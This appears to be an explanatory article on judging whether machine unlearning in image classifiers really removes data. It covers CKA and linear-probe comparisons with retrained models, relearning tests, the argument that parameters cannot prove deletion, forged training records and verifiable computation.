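### How to compare features

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares which images two models represent as similar. Comparing features one by one doesn't work, because two training runs may use different features for the same job.

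1. Run the same images through both models and subtract each feature's average.
2. For each model, make a table with the inner product of the features of every pair of images.
3. Measure how closely the two tables agree.

If X and Y hold the two models' features, with one row for each image, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of a table's product with itself. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and near 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

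A *linear probe* tests whether the network's features still distinguish a forgotten class from the others. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and trains only the new layer on labeled images of every class, including the forgotten one. High accuracy on the forgotten class means a weighted sum of the features is enough to recognize it.

### Methods that mostly change the last layer

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, made ResNet-50 classifiers forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen at random. They then tested the classifiers' features on other datasets, including photographs of 200 bird species. Their nearest-neighbor test labels each photograph by a vote among the five labeled photographs with the most similar features.

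| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Nearest-neighbor accuracy on birds | CKA with retrained model on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 0.82 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| Pseudo-labels | 1.0% | 79.5% | 43.3% | 0.85 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 0.10 |

The pseudo-label method trains the model to give each forget-set image the label to which the original model assigns the highest probability outside the forgotten classes. The resulting model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets is close to that of a retrained model. But its features distinguish birds as well as the original model's do, whereas the retrained model's are clearly worse. DUCK, which moves the features of forgotten images toward the nearest wrong class, comes closer to the retrained model on the bird test.

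Every unlearned model had a higher CKA with the original model than with the retrained one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each unlearned model started as the original, while the retrained model came from a separate training run. Even two retrained models would not have identical features. The retrained model in the table has a CKA of 1.00 only because it is compared with itself.

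The choice of forget set also matters. When Kim, Cha and Kim removed random classes, the retrained model's features were still very similar to the original's, with a CKA of about 0.88, probably because many related classes remained. They therefore also removed the classes most similar to those in the test collections. As they increased the number removed from 100 to 300, the pseudo-label method still scored high on accuracy, but its score for matching the retrained model's features fell.

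Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) show this more directly in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They ran several unlearning methods on the last layer alone, so the original model's features did not change. When they used the random-labels method to forget one CIFAR-10 class, training only the last layer gave 0% accuracy on that class and 93.4% on the others. Training the whole network gave 0% and 92.9%.

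Gao and colleagues also explain how this can happen. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around an average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. If both the average and the weights are (3, 4), the score for the class is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. They prove that, in an idealized network whose class averages stay fixed, a form of gradient ascent reverses and shrinks these weights. With weights of (−1.5, −2), the score becomes −12.5, so the model stops predicting that class even though its features still cluster as before.

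### What a probe finds in a retrained model

Gao and colleagues also trained linear probes on models that had to forget a single class. The table shows accuracy on that class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, model's own output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
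| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The retrained CIFAR-10 model had no training images from the forgotten class, but a probe on its features still correctly classified 77.4% of that class's images. Features learned from birds and ships can help identify airplanes, and the probe also trains on labeled images of the forgotten class. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model kept anything from the forget set.

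Probe accuracy, like the forget loss, must be compared with that of a retrained model. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with random labels left it 15 points above the retrained model's, SCRUB came close to matching it, and NegGrad+ left it 10 points below. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored higher than the original, so all three unlearned models scored below the retrained one.

Gao and colleagues instead want probe accuracy to be as low as possible. They propose tying the last layer's weights to the class averages, so that a method can't succeed just by turning those weights away. Combined with UNSIR, this reduced probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%. That may be useful for making a class hard to relearn, but it is 46 points below the score of a model that had never seen the class.

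### Differences larger than the variation between seeds

Yong and colleagues retrained ten models with different seeds to check whether an unlearned model's features differed from those of the retrained models by more than chance. The models were ResNet-18 classifiers, and the forget set was the airplanes in CIFAR-10. "Amnesiac" in the table is probably the random-labels method, and POUR-P edits the features directly.

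| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Membership test score | CKA with retrained models on forget set | Probe accuracy on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 81.1% | 0.58 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.80 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 40.2% | 0.52 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.60 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.09 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 10.8% | 0.63 | 83.4% |

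Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forget set, and every unlearned model fell below that range. To test how much this depended on the particular retrained models, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten models 10,000 times. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, while an extra retrained model, kept aside as a check, almost never fell outside it. All these networks began from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which may have made the retrained models more alike than models trained from random weights.

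The two feature measures, CKA and probe accuracy, rank the methods differently. SCRUB nearly matches the retrained model on the probe but has a lower CKA than the original model. POUR-P has the highest CKA of the unlearned models in the table and the worst probe accuracy. Probe results also depend on how the evaluator trains the probe and which images they test. With the same dataset and type of network, the retrained model's probe accuracy was 45.1% here and 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a target from one study can't be used in another.

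Yong and colleagues then tried to teach the models the forgotten class, airplanes, again using only five images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90% accuracy on unseen airplanes, after 44–48 passes through the five images. SSD models took 25–35 passes and also stayed more accurate on the other classes. This suggests they had kept something useful for recognizing airplanes, though there were only three runs. SCRUB models needed just 4–5 passes, but their accuracy on every other class fell to zero, presumably because they were labeling every image an airplane. Amnesiac models never reached 90%, although their features were the least like the retrained models' in the table, so unusual features don't always make forgotten data easy to recover.

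None of these three studies shows a real unlearned model that matches the retrained model's losses but still retains information about the data. They report accuracy rather than loss, and in the last table, the membership test distinguishes the unlearned models from the retrained one using outputs alone. The studies are good evidence against relying on low forget-set accuracy, but the proof is still the main support for the claim that a model can match the retrained losses without having forgotten the data.

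All three studies also removed whole classes. Kim, Cha and Kim acknowledge that CKA is not sensitive enough for a single datapoint, because removing one is unlikely to noticeably change the overall arrangement of features.

### The same parameters with and without a datapoint

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even inspecting all of a model's parameters and features can't prove deletion.

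1. Training on data that included a photograph produced certain parameters.
2. Batches without the photograph could have produced the same parameters.
3. The parameters therefore don't reveal whether the photograph was in the training data.
4. No inspection of the finished model alone can prove that the photograph's influence is gone.

The second premise relies on the fact that each training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with one parameter, a batch with slopes of 5 and −1 averages 2, as does one with slopes of 3 and 1. If the photograph supplied the slope of 5, the owner could claim to have used the second batch. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

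With millions of parameters, the match is only approximate. If examples come independently from one distribution, and a single example's update has total variance σ², then the average update over a batch of b examples satisfies

Pr[distance from the expected update ≥ ε] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

If two batches give updates within ε of the expected update, those updates are within 2ε of each other, so large enough batches become interchangeable. But the bound is informative only for very large batches. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.01 for a batch of a million examples but 10 for a batch of a thousand, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Searching through many batches for a close match works much better than the bound suggests. On a small network for handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues forged steps to within about 0.000001 using batches of 1,000.

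The (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning concerns how likely each model is under a fixed training procedure. Forging shows that some sequence of batches could lead to a given model, but not that ordinary retraining would be likely to choose that sequence. Thudi and colleagues conclude that their forging result invalidates approximate unlearning as a comparison of parameters, which is too strong for this definition. They reply that an owner could change how batches are sampled until the two distributions agree, but that would be a different training procedure.

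Their conclusion about proof still holds. Losses can provide strong evidence *against* a claim of deletion, as with the mislabeled cat, but they can't prove that a deletion took place, because a model may have ordinary losses even if its owner deleted nothing.

### What a training record can prove

An owner can instead offer evidence of how the model was produced. One kind of record lists the parameters saved after each training step and the batch used for the next. A verifier reruns some or all of the steps and checks that the results match the record, allowing for small differences between computers. If the record shows that the model was retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, the procedure establishes the deletion, even for a photograph whose loss would hardly change when it was removed from training.

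However, the owner might have forged the record. After a deletion request, they could keep the old model and replace only the batches in the record that contained the photograph. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a verifier would notice. When an attack replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as ordinary hardware noise at two of the three numerical precisions tested, and about 100 times as large at the third.

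Deleting one photograph is easier to fake, because only one example in each affected batch has to change. For single deletions, the error ranged from about the size of hardware noise to nearly 100,000 times as large. The model's owner would have to find a good substitute every time the photograph appeared in training, including early on, when its loss and gradient tend to be large and good substitutes are hard to find.

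Choosing how much error to accept is difficult. Suliman and colleagues found noise of about 0.00000001 when they repeated a step on the same type of graphics processor, but up to 0.000001 on a different type. A verifier who allowed only the smaller amount could reject an honest record. The error was zero with the original hardware, software and deterministic settings, so a verifier with all three can require an exact match.

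Thudi and colleagues recommend controls on where the training data came from and verifiable computation, which produces evidence that a particular calculation took place. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows this approach with zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a claim about a calculation without revealing the private data used in it. It includes defenses against two published forging methods.

Certified unlearning methods need such evidence too. The mathematical proof covers the method as specified, so a company that relies on the proof must also show that it ran that method.

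### Matching the evidence to the purpose

If people can only send a model inputs and read its answers, a trace that never affects any answer can't reveal anything to them. Yong and colleagues accept that output measures remain useful in this setting. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) goes further. It describes comparison with a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and replaces it with a statistical independence condition that evaluators can check on outputs.

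This reply depends on access staying limited. If the owner publishes the parameters or lets customers fine-tune the model, hidden features can matter, as the faster relearning of the SSD models suggests. Even when outsiders see only outputs, matching an average loss isn't enough to protect one person.

| Purpose | What loss comparisons can do | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether an unlearning method behaves like retraining | Provide much of the evidence, if they cover many models and individual examples | Checks on other outputs and features |
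| Limiting what users can learn from a model's answers | Detect many leaks, example by example | Attacks that use the full answers |
| Releasing the parameters or allowing fine-tuning | Rule out obvious failures | Probes and relearning tests, compared with retrained models |
| Proving to a regulator that a deletion took place | Cast doubt on a false claim | A verified record of how the model was produced |
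| Removing a dangerous ability or a whole concept | Show whether the listed examples still have an effect | Tests on examples outside the forget set |

A model retrained without the forget set may be the wrong reference when the goal is to remove an ability or concept. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about what those examples represent. If the forget set holds 100 of 10,000 examples of a dangerous skill, a model retrained without those 100 will probably still have the skill. An unlearned model could match the retrained model's losses exactly and be just as dangerous. The right reference would be a model trained without any of the 10,000 examples.

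The same problem arises when someone has found only part of a batch of corrupted data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* cites experiments in which methods designed to remove known examples failed badly here, because the retain set still contained the corrupted examples nobody had found.
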